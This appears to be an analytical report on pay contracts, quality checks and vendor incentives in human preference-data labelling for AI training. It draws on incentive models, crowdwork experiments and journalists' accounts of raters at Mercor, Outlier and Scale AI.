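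When effort on one part of a job crowds out effort on another, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. A lab could pay some raters per item to check formatting and others by the hour to check facts. Their theory also implies that firms should employ people directly for work that is hard to measure, which fits OpenAI's decision to build its own human data team. But they expect people who work from home to need stronger performance pay, because an employer can't easily keep them from doing other things. These recommendations conflict for remote raters, because the quality of their work is hard to measure, which favours fixed pay, but so is their attendance, which favours pay by results.

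### What a rater gains from haste

A rater who is paid per accepted item can have a strong incentive to rush. In a hypothetical case, each accepted item pays $2, and reviewers accept 98% of careful work and 90% of hasty work. A rater who works carefully finishes 6 items an hour and earns 6 × 0.98 × $2, or $11.76. A rater who rushes finishes 15 items an hour and earns 15 × 0.90 × $2, or $27.

The vendor could fine the rater for each rejected item. Careful work produces 0.12 rejections an hour and hasty work produces 1.5, so the fine F that makes them pay equally well satisfies

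11.76 − 0.12F = 27 − 1.5F

which gives F = $11.04. At that fine, both ways of working pay about $10.43 an hour.

For haste to pay no better than care, the fine must be about five and a half times the piece rate, whatever the rate is. Doubling the rate from $2 to $4 doubles the gain from haste and raises the fine needed to about $22. Better checking is more effective. If reviewers rejected 61% of hasty items instead of 10%, no fine would be needed. If they read only one item in ten and accepted the rest unread, the fine would have to be about $128 at the $2 rate.

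A vendor would struggle to collect $128 from someone who earns $2 an item, so dismissal is the more realistic threat. Suppose the project lasts six weeks, at 40 hours a week, and the vendor always dismisses hasty raters after the first week. A rater earns an extra $610 that week by rushing. If the rater's next-best job pays $10 an hour, losing the remaining five weeks costs only $352, so even certain dismissal doesn't deter haste. Higher pay does help here, because at $4 an item a rater gains about $1,220 from a hasty week but loses about $2,700 by being dismissed.

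### The vendor in the middle

A vendor can profit from hurried work, so it may not be the neutral enforcer assumed so far. Suppose a lab orders 10,000 accepted items at $2.70 each. If the vendor pays careful raters $2 an item, it spends $20,000 on wages and keeps $7,000. If the raters hurry, the vendor can cut their pay to 87 cents an item and they will still make $11.76 an hour. Wages then fall to about $8,700, and the vendor's profit rises to about $18,300.

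At 87 cents an item, a careful rater makes only $5.12 an hour and will probably leave or speed up. Moral hazard has then led to adverse selection, which can happen without anyone at the vendor asking for careless work. A manager who sees that raters still sign up at the lower rate, and that the lab still accepts the items, may consider the cut ordinary good management.

Fines don't necessarily help either. If the vendor keeps the money, it may prefer a fine slightly too small to deter rushing. At $10.50 per rejected item, raters still earn more by rushing than by working carefully, and the vendor collects $15.75 an hour from each rater who rushes.

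Insisting on care thus costs the vendor about $11,300 on this order, before it pays any reviewers. To make that worthwhile, the lab could charge the vendor for rejected items. Hasty raters produce about 1,111 rejections for 10,000 accepted items and careful raters about 204, so the charge would have to be roughly $12.45 per rejection, more than four times the price of an item. Even then, the vendor could avoid the charge by screening out items that looked likely to fail the lab's check before delivery, so the lab would be paying for the vendor's knowledge of its check rather than for careful reading.

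Under an hourly contract, the vendor earns more if it enforces care, but it can earn just as much by padding hours. Careful raters need about 1,700 hours to complete the order and hasty ones about 740, so a vendor that adds 35% to wages earns $7,000 from careful work and about $3,050 from hasty work.

### Threats, rivals and tests

Vendors want to be hired again, which gives them a reason to do careful work. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, examine how far the threat of ending a relationship can enforce a promise without the courts. In the example, the vendor gains $11,300 by tolerating haste and would earn $7,000 on each later order it filled carefully. If the lab always noticed haste and left, the prospect of two more orders would be enough to keep the vendor honest. If the lab had only a one-in-ten chance of noticing, the vendor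 would need the prospect of about sixteen. The threat of losing a customer worth $100 million a year must be considerable, but mainly for faults the lab is likely to find.

Reputation and competition do not reliably ensure quality. Dulleck and colleagues tested both, along with liability and verification, in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants, who played sellers and customers under 16 combinations of rules. Making sellers liable for inadequate treatment greatly improved the results. Letting customers verify the treatment had at best a minor effect, contrary to the theory. Letting customers recognise sellers they had dealt with before, so that sellers could build reputations, changed little. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but without liability, sellers still often supplied cheap treatments that were inadequate.

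These customers could see at once when a treatment had failed, which labs often cannot do. The game was also short, and customers knew only their own experience with each seller, whereas labs employ specialists and researchers talk to one another. Dulleck and colleagues contrast their results with earlier experiments on goods whose quality becomes clear after use, where both reputation and competition improved quality. This suggests that competition between vendors will reduce broken files and late deliveries but may do little to reduce flattering or long-winded answers.

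A lab with two vendors can also send the same items to both and compare the labels. That would expose a vendor whose raters were guessing, but if both sets of raters were biased toward longer answers, their agreement would falsely reassure the lab.

Paying raters by the hour is the remedy that follows most directly from Holmstrom and Milgrom. It depends on their assumption that people will do some careful work without a bonus, which seems plausible for a doctor interested in the cases but less so for someone rating their four-hundredth pair of the week. If a vendor pays by the hour but drops anyone who completes fewer than 15 items, raters still have a reason to rush, as they would under a piece rate.

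Labs can probably best guard against exaggerated claims about data quality by running their own tests. Hu, Wainwright and Bates (2026), in *Buying Data of Unknown Quality*, design an auction in which each vendor states a price and the variance of its data, a measure of how noisy it is. The lab multiplies the two and buys from the vendor with the lowest score. If one vendor charges $2 an item with a variance of 4 and another charges $3 with a variance of 2, the scores are 8 and 6, and the more expensive vendor wins. It receives $4 an item, the price at which its score would equal its rival's.

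If the lab simply trusted vendors' claims, the winner could claim a variance of 1, collect $8 an item and deliver half as many. Hu and colleagues therefore let the lab test the delivered data and cancel the deal if the data looks much noisier than the vendor claimed. Even a lenient test makes large exaggerations unprofitable, and the remaining distortion shrinks as the order grows. Similarly, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that written descriptions of a dataset inform buyers only if somebody punishes false ones, since otherwise a careless vendor can write as good a description as a careful one.

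But Hu and colleagues assume that a single number can describe each vendor's quality and that this quality is fixed, which leaves out raters' effort. That number measures noise but not bias, so raters who always choose the longer answer would score well.

### Careless in which direction?

None of these theories shows that careless work favours any particular kind of answer. Akerlof's cars are good or bad, Dulleck and Kerschbamer's treatments work or don't, and Liu and colleagues assume that inattentive raters choose at random.

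A rater paid per accepted item probably wouldn't label by tossing a coin, because other shortcuts can earn more. Suppose reviewers label each item themselves and accept the rater's label only if it matches theirs. A coin toss will match half the time. If the reviewers prefer the longer answer in 70% of pairs, a rater who always picks the longer one will match them 70% of the time, with no more effort. At 15 items an hour and $2 per accepted item, tossing a coin earns $15 an hour and picking the longer answer earns $21. The hasty rater in the earlier example had 90% of items accepted, which would require either a very good shortcut or very lenient reviewers.

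With an added fine of $1 per rejected item, tossing a coin earns $7.50 an hour, less than the $11.64 from careful work, but picking the longer answer still earns $16.50. Any fine between about 44 cents and $2.11 makes coin-tossing less profitable than careful work but leaves picking the longer answer more profitable. Quality control in this range therefore turns random label error into systematic bias toward longer answers, without removing careless work.

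That result depends on many raters finding the same shortcut for predicting the reviewers' choices. If some pick the longer answer, some the more confident one and others the one with more bullet points, their errors will partly cancel.

Low effort can also skew a model even when raters don't share a shortcut. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory implies that raters will neglect whatever reviewers don't check. If reviewers check layout but not facts, raters' random errors about facts can let a well-laid-out falsehood beat a plain truth, as in the earlier case.

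A rater who always clicks on the left-hand answer is as careless as one who always picks the longer answer, but does far less harm if the software shuffles the answers, because the resulting errors are random.

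## Checks and bonuses: models and trials of quality control

Vendors and labs mostly check whether raters are guessing. The usual checks are much worse at catching a rater who always picks the longer answer, and some would give that rater a higher score than a careful one.

### Questions with known answers

A vendor that uses golden questions hides test items with known answers among the ordinary ones. It counts how many each rater gets right and uses the score to decide whether to pay a bonus or stop offering work. Raters don't know which items are tests, so they have a reason to be careful with all of them.

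Liu and colleagues model a rater who reads each item carefully with probability η and otherwise guesses. If careful reading always leads to the known answer, the rater gets a golden question right with probability η + (1 − η)/2 = (1 + η)/2, which is 95% when η = 0.9 and 80% when η = 0.6.

Suppose a vendor sets 20 golden questions and pays a bonus for at least 18 right answers. If p is the probability of getting one question right, the probability of earning the bonus is

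p²⁰ + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + 190p¹⁸(1 − p)²

where the terms cover 20, 19 and 18 right answers. The rater with η = 0.9 passes about 92% of the time and the one with η = 0.6 about 21%. One in 13 of the better raters therefore misses out, and one in five of the worse ones gets the bonus anyway. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 90, the pass rates are about 99% and 0.6%.

The longer test is expensive. If a rater labels 1,000 items a week, a tenth of the pay goes on answers the vendor already has. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend using between a few tens of questions and a hundred. They warn that raters can game a smaller set, presumably because raters who talk to each other soon learn which items everyone has seen.

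A golden question also needs an answer that is certain, and it has to look like an ordinary item. Few preference pairs have such an answer, so Liu, Cai and colleagues use a reward model to select the pairs it is most confident about, which experts can then screen. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's preference matched the recorded label for over 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most confident about.

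This saves experts' time, but it tests raters on the easiest pairs and may build the reward model's biases into the test. A model that favors longer answers will be most confident where the better answer is also the longer one. If the longer answer is right on 18 of the 20 questions, a rater who always picks it passes every time. A lab can prevent this by making the shorter answer right on half of the questions, so that the same rater gets only ten right. It can do the same for confident wording or bullet points, but only if somebody has thought of the shortcut beforehand.

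Liu, Cai and colleagues tested golden questions on 90 people from Prolific, a website that finds participants for paid studies. Each person saw nine pairs of answers, mostly to harmful requests, and had to pick the safer answer in each. Two of the nine were golden questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the golden questions looked like the rest. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added sentence telling them which answer to select, a common way for surveys to catch people who aren't reading.

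People who passed the disguised questions got 92.2% of the other seven items right, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. For the labelled questions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised questions separated good raters from bad ones better, with a gap of 11 points rather than 7, but a single mistake on seven items lowers a person's score by 14 points, so the difference could easily be luck. The labelled questions may also have confused people. In one, the "right" answer was advice on humiliating an ex on social media, although the general instructions asked for the safer answer.

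Everyone in the experiment could earn the bonus, so the experiment cannot show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The seven ordinary items also had fairly clear answers, so the results provide little evidence about close calls, where carelessness is hardest to detect.

### Experts and repeated questions

When there is no known answer, a lab can ask an expert to label some of the same items and count how often the expert and the rater agree. In Liu and colleagues' model, the probability that they agree on an item is

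P(agree) = 1/2 + cη/2, where c = 4(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

Here p is the probability that a careful rater prefers the first answer, and q is the probability that the expert does. If both are 0.7, c is 0.16. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, while a guesser agrees with the expert 50% of the time.

It takes hundreds of items to tell 58% from 50% reliably. Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four public preference datasets, even a perfect test would need 100 to 500 items per rater. The fourth dataset needs far fewer because most of its preferences are clear. If a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to redo a large part of that work. As Liu and colleagues observe, a lab that could afford this might as well hire the experts to do the labelling, but it would then need someone to check the experts' labels.

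Comparing raters with one another is cheaper but less informative, because the second rater may be careless too. If both have η = 0.6, they agree on only about 53% of such pairs. Some statistics, such as Cohen's kappa, subtract the agreement expected by chance. This makes it easier to compare tasks with different numbers of options, but it cannot show why raters disagree.

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) gives an example of that problem, using ordinary chatbot users who choose between answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Suppose a user picks the stronger model's answer 60% of the time. The user may be reading every pair and only mildly prefer the stronger model. Or the stronger model's answer may always be better, and the user may be reading one pair in five and guessing on the rest. Both cases produce the same data, so Cai and Li have to use outside knowledge about how much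 better the stronger model is.

Liu and colleagues prefer self-consistency monitoring, in which raters unknowingly label some items twice. The probability that the two labels match is

P(match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ allows for careful raters who change their minds. If δ is 0.02, a fully careful rater matches 99% of the time, one with η = 0.6 about 79%, and a guesser 50%. These gaps are much wider than with expert review. The standard measure of how much one check reveals about η is its Fisher information, which here equals c²/(1 − c²η²), with 1 − δ taking the place of c for repeated items. For a rater with η = 0.9, one repeated item reveals as much as about 165 expert reviews of pairs like those above.

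That comparison makes self-consistency look slightly better than it is. A careful rater who finds two answers almost equally good may well choose differently the second time, so δ is probably larger on the close calls that make expert review inefficient. The formula also assumes that someone who read an item carefully once will do so again. If attention varies independently between readings, η² replaces η in the formula, and the rater with η = 0.6 matches only 68% of the time. The lab could allow for both problems if it measured them.

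A more serious weakness is that a rater who always picks the longer answer gets a perfect score. Liu and colleagues designed the check to distinguish careful raters from those who guess, so it doesn't catch a rater who consistently applies a simple rule.

### Paying raters to predict one another

Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays raters according to how well their answers predict another rater's. In a version that Dasgupta and Ghosh published in 2013, a rater earns money for agreeing with another rater on the same item and loses money for agreeing with that rater's answers to different items. If two raters always click on the left, their gains and losses cancel and they earn nothing. If everyone else is honest and careful, a rater does best by being honest and careful too.

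But raters may score even higher if they all use the same shortcut. Take pairs of answers, shown in shuffled order, where 70% of careful raters prefer the same answer. Two careful raters agree on 58% of shared items and 50% of unrelated ones, for a score of 8 points. Two raters who always pick the longer answer agree on all the shared items and half the unrelated ones, for a score of 50 points. They can do this without conspiring because length is easy to see and each can guess that the other will notice it.

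Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, tested a related method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, as one of 14 incentive schemes on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The method asks workers to answer a question and predict other workers' answers, then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. According to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011), workers without any special incentive got 2.08 answers right on average. The truth serum raised this by almost half an answer, as did a penalty for disagreeing with other workers. Purely social incentives made no measurable difference.

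The questions in that experiment had right answers, so a worker trying to predict the others' answers had good reason to look for the correct ones. In a preference task, the same payment rewards raters for predicting what others like, including any bias they share.

### Why raters stay near the pass mark

Liu and colleagues also ask how well a lab can do with the best possible contract if it sees only the results of its checks. They compare it with an ideal lab that observes η directly and pays raters just enough for the level of care it wants. In a real lab, pay has to depend partly on luck, and risk-averse raters want higher pay to accept that. The shortfall is the difference between the two labs' net benefits, where net benefit is the value of the labels minus wages.

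With a pass-or-fail bonus, this shortfall may not vanish quickly as the test gets longer, because raters can respond to a more accurate test by taking less care. If a careful rater's level of care never changed, the probability of failing would fall exponentially with the number of questions.

In the example with 20 golden questions, raising η from 0.90 to 0.94 increases the chance of passing from 92% to 98%. With 100 questions, the same change increases the chance only from 98.9% to almost 100%. If the bonus is $10, the extra care is worth about 55 cents on the short test and 11 cents on the long one. A rater who takes less care, with η = 0.86, still passes the long test 91% of the time. As the test gets longer, the most profitable level of care moves closer to the pass mark, so some risk of failing remains.

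Liu, Cai and colleagues give the clearest derivation, for test scores that follow a normal curve. A little extra care increases the rater's expected pay at the rate

W·√(n/2π)·exp(−n(θ − τ)²/2)

where W is the bonus, n the number of test items, θ the rater's level of care and τ the pass mark. This is a bell curve centred on the pass mark, and it gets taller and narrower as n grows. Raters take more care until the extra pay no longer covers the extra effort, whose cost doesn't depend on n. Because √n grows, the exponential term at that point must shrink like 1/√n, which puts the rater about √(log n) standard errors above the pass mark. The chance of failing from there is proportional to 1/√(n log n), and so are the cost of the risk and the shortfall.

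When pay is proportional to the score, a little extra care always raises expected pay by the same amount, so raters have no pass mark to aim just above. Luck still affects their pay, but the variance of an average of n scores is proportional to 1/n, and the shortfall shrinks at that rate. Liu and colleagues prove that no other contract can make it shrink faster. Going from 20 checks to 100 cuts the shortfall to about 20% of its former size with proportional pay and about 36% with a pass-or-fail bonus. These figures are rough, since the formulas describe what happens when n is large.

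A lab might still choose a pass mark because, as Liu, Cai and colleagues point out, it gives more direct control over how careful raters are. Which contract does better also depends on the assumptions. If raters didn't mind risk, proportional pay would leave no shortfall, however few items the lab checked. If they could choose only between a few distinct levels of care, the shortfall would shrink exponentially under a pass-or-fail bonus as the lab checked more items, and more slowly under proportional pay. Continuous choice seems more realistic, since a rater can read a little more or less of each answer.

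The model also fixes the number of labels each rater produces, so raters have no reason to rush through more of them, and it assumes that the lab knows how much effort careful rating takes. Its most important assumption is that careless raters guess. A lab that pays for matching labels on repeated items will get more consistent raters, but the easiest way to be consistent is to always pick the longer answer.

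### When better pay buys better work

Extra pay often gets people to do more work without doing it any better. Mason and Watts (2009) paid people one of three rates to put jumbled traffic-camera images, taken two seconds apart, back in order. Better-paid people did more of the work but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, so the higher rate didn't make them feel better paid. The way Mason and Watts structured the pay mattered more than the amount.

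*Motivation and incentives in an online labor market* likewise reports that performance pay greatly increased how much people produced. The British foundation Nesta describes an experiment in which higher pay sometimes made people label information about disasters less accurately, though the researchers struggled to recruit enough participants.

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) explains why such results vary so much. It reports experiments with four Mechanical Turk tasks, in which workers received a base payment of $0.50 and some could also earn a $1 bonus for good work.

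| Task | Workers | Did more time go with better work? | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 20 planted typos | 1,000 | Yes, 0.42 more typos per minute | 1.3 more typos found |
| Spotting differences in 20 pairs of images | 800 invited | Yes, 0.17 more right answers per minute | Better results than any other form of pay |
| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | No | None overall |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No | None |

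The bonus helped only in the tasks where people who spent more time did better. Workers already transcribed 95.2% of the handwriting correctly, so they had little room to improve. They got only 75.4% of the speech right, but listening harder apparently didn't help them understand the accents. Ho and colleagues suggest that employers run a small pilot at fixed pay and offer a bonus only if slower workers do better.

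The proofreading task also shows why higher pay sometimes improves work without a bonus for quality. Workers who received an unconditional extra dollar found 1.3 more typos too. When Ho and colleagues instead promised to pay anyone who found at least one typo, workers found 1.5 fewer than those without that promise. People who don't know how good their work has to be take more care to avoid rejection, especially when they have more to lose. Rewarding quality was still cheaper, at an average of $0.97 per worker compared with $1.50 for the unconditional bonus.

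In a further experiment with the proofreading task, the number of typos workers had to find to earn a bonus made little difference, within limits. They did better than the control group whether they had to find 25% or 75% of the typos that others found. A requirement to find all of them had no clear effect, perhaps because some people gave up. The size of the bonus mattered more. Five cents did almost nothing, while larger bonuses helped, with diminishing returns. This may explain why some earlier trials found little benefit from performance pay. Shaw, Horton and Chen, for example, had offered bonuses of only three cents.

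Changes in a bonus may matter more than its size. In *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, Yin and colleagues (2013) found that the size of the initial bonus affected neither quality nor effort. But when workers did two similar tasks in a row, raising the bonus for the second improved both, and lowering it worsened both. If raters react the same way, a vendor that cuts its rates halfway through a project may get worse labels than one that paid the lower rate all along.

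Extra effort improves some preference ratings more than others. A rater who spends longer on a pair of responses can check more facts and notice more contradictions, so a bonus for catching errors should help. More time probably won't improve a judgment about which of two jokes is funnier, and a bonus for matching the reviewer's answer may just lead the rater to learn what the reviewer prefers.

In a large experiment, people offered a bonus for accuracy were no more accurate than those who weren't. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Each person checked ten tables for £1.95, and half could also win £0.75 by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

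The bonus may have been too small. Someone with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence from it, about 4% of the base pay. The difficulty of the task was probably a bigger obstacle. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. A larger prize might have got people to study the rules, though many would probably still have misunderstood them.

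Extra work had a clearer effect than extra money. Beck and colleagues required half the participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and this group rejected fewer suggestions. They missed more of the planted errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. Judged by accuracy alone, the change would have looked like an improvement, although it had shifted people's mistakes towards accepting the AI's incorrect suggestions.

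This is good experimental evidence that saving effort can systematically bias labels, at least when one label takes less work than the other. Preference tasks often have a similar imbalance. For example, if raters have to write an explanation only when they reject both answers, they will probably do so too rarely.

The form of payment can have a similar effect. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues, compared volunteers and paid workers on a labelling task and found that different ways of paying the same wage led to different biases. This means a lab can change the kind of mistakes it gets without changing what it spends, though the study covered only one task and doesn't show which bias a given contract would produce in preference data.

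### What an agreement guarantee certifies

A lab that negotiates a minimum agreement rate gets a guarantee that raters resemble one another, or that they resemble the reviewers.

In the earlier example, 30% of the pool's raters always pick the longer answer, and the rest read carefully and prefer the shorter one 60% of the time. The table gives the average scores that three kinds of rater would get in that pool. It assumes that careful raters always find the right answer to a golden question and change their minds on 1% of repeated items.

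| Check | Careful rater | Guesser | Always picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with another rater from the pool | 48% | 50% | 58% |
| Agreement with a careful expert | 52% | 50% | 40% |
| Same label on a repeated item | 99% | 50% | 100% |
| Golden questions, longer answer right on 18 of 20 | 100% | 50% | 90% |
| Golden questions, longer answer right on 10 of 20 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

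A vendor that drops the raters who agree least with the pool will drop the careful ones first, and the problem gets worse as they leave. Once half the remaining raters always pick the longer answer, those raters agree with the pool 70% of the time, while the careful ones agree with it only 46% of the time.

An expert can expose this shortcut only if they don't take it themselves. Vendors often promote raters to reviewer, and a reviewer promoted for agreeing with other raters may well share their habits.

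Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality in a similar way when raters see the same AI suggestion. Using their numbers, if each person independently has a 31% chance of catching an error, two people will agree 57% of the time, and in 83% of those cases both will have accepted the wrong figure. A majority vote of three accepts it 77% of the time, compared with 69% for a single person. Raters who secretly consult the same chatbot could cause the same problem in data that the lab believes is entirely human.

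Agreement checks can also remove honest people whose judgment differs from the majority's. Suppose an expert finds the first of two answers less offensive 80% of the time, while a careful rater from another community does so 20% of the time. They agree on only 32% of such pairs, whereas someone guessing at random would agree with the expert on 50%. The rater would be more likely to keep the job by guessing without reading the answers, and more likely still by imitating the expert.

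Under Coyne's extension model, the low score is correct, because this rater isn't applying the designers' standards. The check is mistaken only if the lab wanted the community's own view.

Cai and Li's method for filtering chatbot users could have the same effect. It treats users as attentive if they usually prefer the stronger model's answers, and trains on their labels. A user who reads everything and consistently prefers the weaker model, perhaps because its answers are shorter, would look inattentive. Cai and Li cannot easily use golden questions or repeats instead, because users choose their own prompts and don't have to label anything twice.

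Repeated items would show that the rater from the other community is consistent, but a rater who always picks the longer answer would also pass this check. To tell the two apart, a lab has to change the items. It could pad the shorter answer in a pair with harmless filler until it is the longer one, then show the pair again. A rater who chooses by length will switch answers, while one with an unusual but considered opinion mostly won't.

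## Inside vendor projects: leaked documents, worker accounts and surveys

Golden questions and repeated items work best when a project keeps the same instructions and raters from week to week. People who rate for the largest vendors describe much less orderly projects. Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 of them for *You Could Be Next*, published in March 2026 by The Verge and New York magazine. Most asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

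### From the lab's order to the rater's clock

Dzieza traces much of the disorder to the labs. For example, a lab finds that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a vendor to recruit chemists. They work until they have produced enough data for a batch, and then the project stops while the lab tests how the batch affects its model. The lab may then ask for a slightly different kind of data. If the new instructions make each task longer, the vendor's cost estimate is too low, and the vendor cuts pay or tries to make raters work faster.

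Suppose a vendor quotes a lab $300 a task, expecting each task to take five hours at $45 an hour. It would spend $225 on wages and keep $75. If new instructions stretch the task to seven hours, wages rise to $315 and the vendor loses $15 per task. To keep its $75, it can cut pay to about $32 an hour or hold raters to five hours. If it limits the hours, raters have to skip two hours of work on each task, and the lab probably won't know what they skipped.

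Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose, time limits shrank and pay fell as projects went on. This is puzzling because Mercor mainly charges by the hour, so it should benefit from longer tasks. Labs may well hold Mercor to an estimate of hours per task, which would make an hourly contract work much like a price per item. Only about half a dozen labs buy this data in bulk, and a vendor whose tasks take twice as long as promised is unlikely to win the next eight-figure contract.

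A retail expert working as a rater for Mercor had to write requests that a model would fail at. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She switched off the software that tracked her work, asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a request they couldn't answer, and had another chatbot make the result sound more human. This is the clearest case of how a shorter deadline can change the data. The lab was paying for an expert's knowledge of where models fail, but at least part of what it got was chatbots' guesses about their own weaknesses.

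Other raters kept up their standards by working unpaid. Chris, who used to write for reality television, turned the tracker off while he read instructions and whenever he passed the target time. The pressure may not have harmed the lab, because he did the extra work on his own time. But his time records would make the target look realistic, which gives a manager no reason to relax it. Time logs are also poor evidence of care, since a rater who reads for an hour off the clock can log the same 20 minutes as one who skims.

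Chris also saw colleagues post that they had gone over the target on a difficult task and hoped it would be all right. The next day they would be gone. Raters who see this will stop mentioning difficult tasks, and the vendor then loses its best source of information about confusing instructions. On Surge's platform, raters often learn that they have lost the job only when they log in and find no tasks and no explanation. They never find out which of their labels, if any, were wrong.

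Short projects also make the threat of dismissal less effective at preventing careless work. In *I Work in Hollywood* (Fowler, 2026), the screenwriter and journalist Ruth Fowler reports having had 20 contracts with five platforms in eight months. If they had run one after another, they would have lasted about 12 days each on average. In the earlier example, a rater dismissed after a hasty first week lost $352 on a six-week project, but would lose only $70 on a two-week project.

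Dzieza's interviewees still feared removal, often because they had no other income, and they expected to be removed for working too slowly. Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect this when an employer can time the work to the second but has no comparable measure of how carefully someone read. Reviewers also seem to have been scarce. In an extract that Longreads published, Fowler describes queuing on a 24-hour video call to discuss a task with a reviewer.

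### Work that the timer throws away

Outlier, Scale AI's platform for hiring people to train language models, also times its raters. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 long interviews with raters for Outlier and its competitors. Raters who run out of time can abandon the task or continue at a lower rate. Some projects have a second time limit, after which the rater is paid nothing and the system discards the work.

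A teacher with a PhD told AlgorithmWatch about spending two hours reworking a document in which the system had flagged two problems. The teacher fixed one and was still looking for the other when the time ran out. The sociologist Milagros Miceli said it was "super common" for platforms to refuse to pay for tasks they regard as unfinished.

A timer like this can skew a dataset even if all the remaining labels are correct. It removes the tasks that take longest, which probably include many where the rater had to look something up or the better answer was not obvious, so the lab receives too few difficult cases. A rater who has lost two hours' pay this way also has good reason to guess next time.

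Unpaid training gives raters a reason to skim the instructions. John, a PhD student from Brighton, earned $15 an hour on Outlier. Over three months he did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training, so he averaged $11.25 an hour. He once spent two hours preparing for a project that never began. A rater who skimmed NVIDIA's instructions could easily miss the line about preferring the shorter answer in a tie and go back to picking whichever looked more thorough.

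Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions. Mercor spokesperson Heidi Hagberg told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time as customers' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something more like a full-time job. Neither company's response covers how short deadlines affect the data.

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on American data workers, includes the same complaints, with sections on time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics. But unions and campaigners look for bad conditions, and raters with a grievance are more likely to talk to a journalist. Dzieza also met a playwright who was making $10,000 a month. About 30,000 people work on Mercor's platform each week, so 30 interviews across the industry can show that a practice exists but not how common it is.

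### The same job for $16 an hour

In early November 2025, Mercor told workers that their project for Meta was ending because of "scope changes". About 5,000 people, according to Dzieza, had been tagging the contents of Instagram videos for $21 an hour, and Mercor had said the work would last until the end of the year. They soon received an invitation to another project, Nova, which turned out to be the same job for $16 an hour.

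Nova also came with less support. Mercor had deleted the help channels and every other chat channel except two, and had stopped raters from messaging each other directly. Raters could not find any team leaders. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in those states, but that people already on the project could continue at $16 if they wanted.

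Mercor may have cut pay to increase its profit or because Meta demanded a lower price. If Meta's price did not change and Mercor had been earning its average 2025 margin of 27% on the project, the pay cut would have raised that margin to about 44%.

The effect on the tags is harder to predict. Mason and Watts found that people on lower rates did less work but were just as accurate, whereas Yin and colleagues found that lowering a bonus between two similar tasks worsened results on the second. Nova more closely resembles the bonus experiment, since many of the same people did the same job for less. Mercor and Meta could compare tags from before and after the change, but they would struggle to separate the effect of lower pay from the effect of losing the help channels.

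The cut probably also changed who did the work. Katya, a writer with a graduate degree whom Mercor invited to join Nova, decided the money wasn't worth it and applied for a job in a coffee shop. People with better alternatives tend to leave first. But some of those who stayed may have been excellent raters who badly needed the money, so adverse selection may not have been severe.

If Nova's raters did hurry, their mistakes were probably skewed towards missing objects, especially small or briefly visible ones, rather than tagging objects that weren't there. But tagging videos is very different from choosing between a chatbot's answers, so the case is better evidence of how a vendor treats raters than of bias in preference data.

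### Spam on Google's project

The most detailed documents about bad submissions come from Scale AI. In 2025, the business magazine Inc. reported on internal records from March 2023 to April 2024 about "Bulba Experts", a program for training Google's AI. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* says the program was supposed to employ experts, but contributors flooded it with what Scale called spam, defined in the documents as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes".

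The business pressure in this case was to find many people quickly for a very large customer. A former manager who reviewed work on Remotasks, another Scale platform, told Inc. that the customer required certain degrees but that nobody checked whether raters had them. By the manager's account, the team that assigned raters once sent over 800 spammers, who went through all the tasks. There were too few reviewers to catch everyone, and many spammers were paid for nonsense. Some who were caught disguised their location and came back.

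Antonio Casilli's *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership* accuses Scale of deliberately mismatching workers and tasks to justify low pay. Overloaded managers could cause similar mismatches unintentionally. A vendor that doesn't check degrees can also charge for experts while supplying generalists, much like the unchecked sellers in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model.

Scale disputes the story. Its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said that it was full of inaccuracies and that the documents showed "clear safeguards" for removing spam before customers received anything. Inc., as quoted in *AI Management* (2025), only raises the question of whether the episode affected Google's data. Internal complaints about spam partly show that somebody was looking for it, and a vendor with no such records would be more worrying. The documents establish that raters submitted a lot of rubbish, but they give no error rate for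 the data that Google accepted, and Google may have discarded some of that data before training.

Filtering can also change the mix of spam that remains. Suppose raters submit 100 pieces each of gibberish, false information and machine-written reasoning. Reviewers catch 95 pieces of the gibberish, 60 of the false information and only 30 of the machine-written reasoning, because it reads well. Spam falls from 300 pieces to 115, but the machine-written share rises from a third to 61%. Gibberish would mostly have added random error. Machine-written reasoning teaches a model to imitate ChatGPT, including any mistakes that ChatGPT makes consistently.

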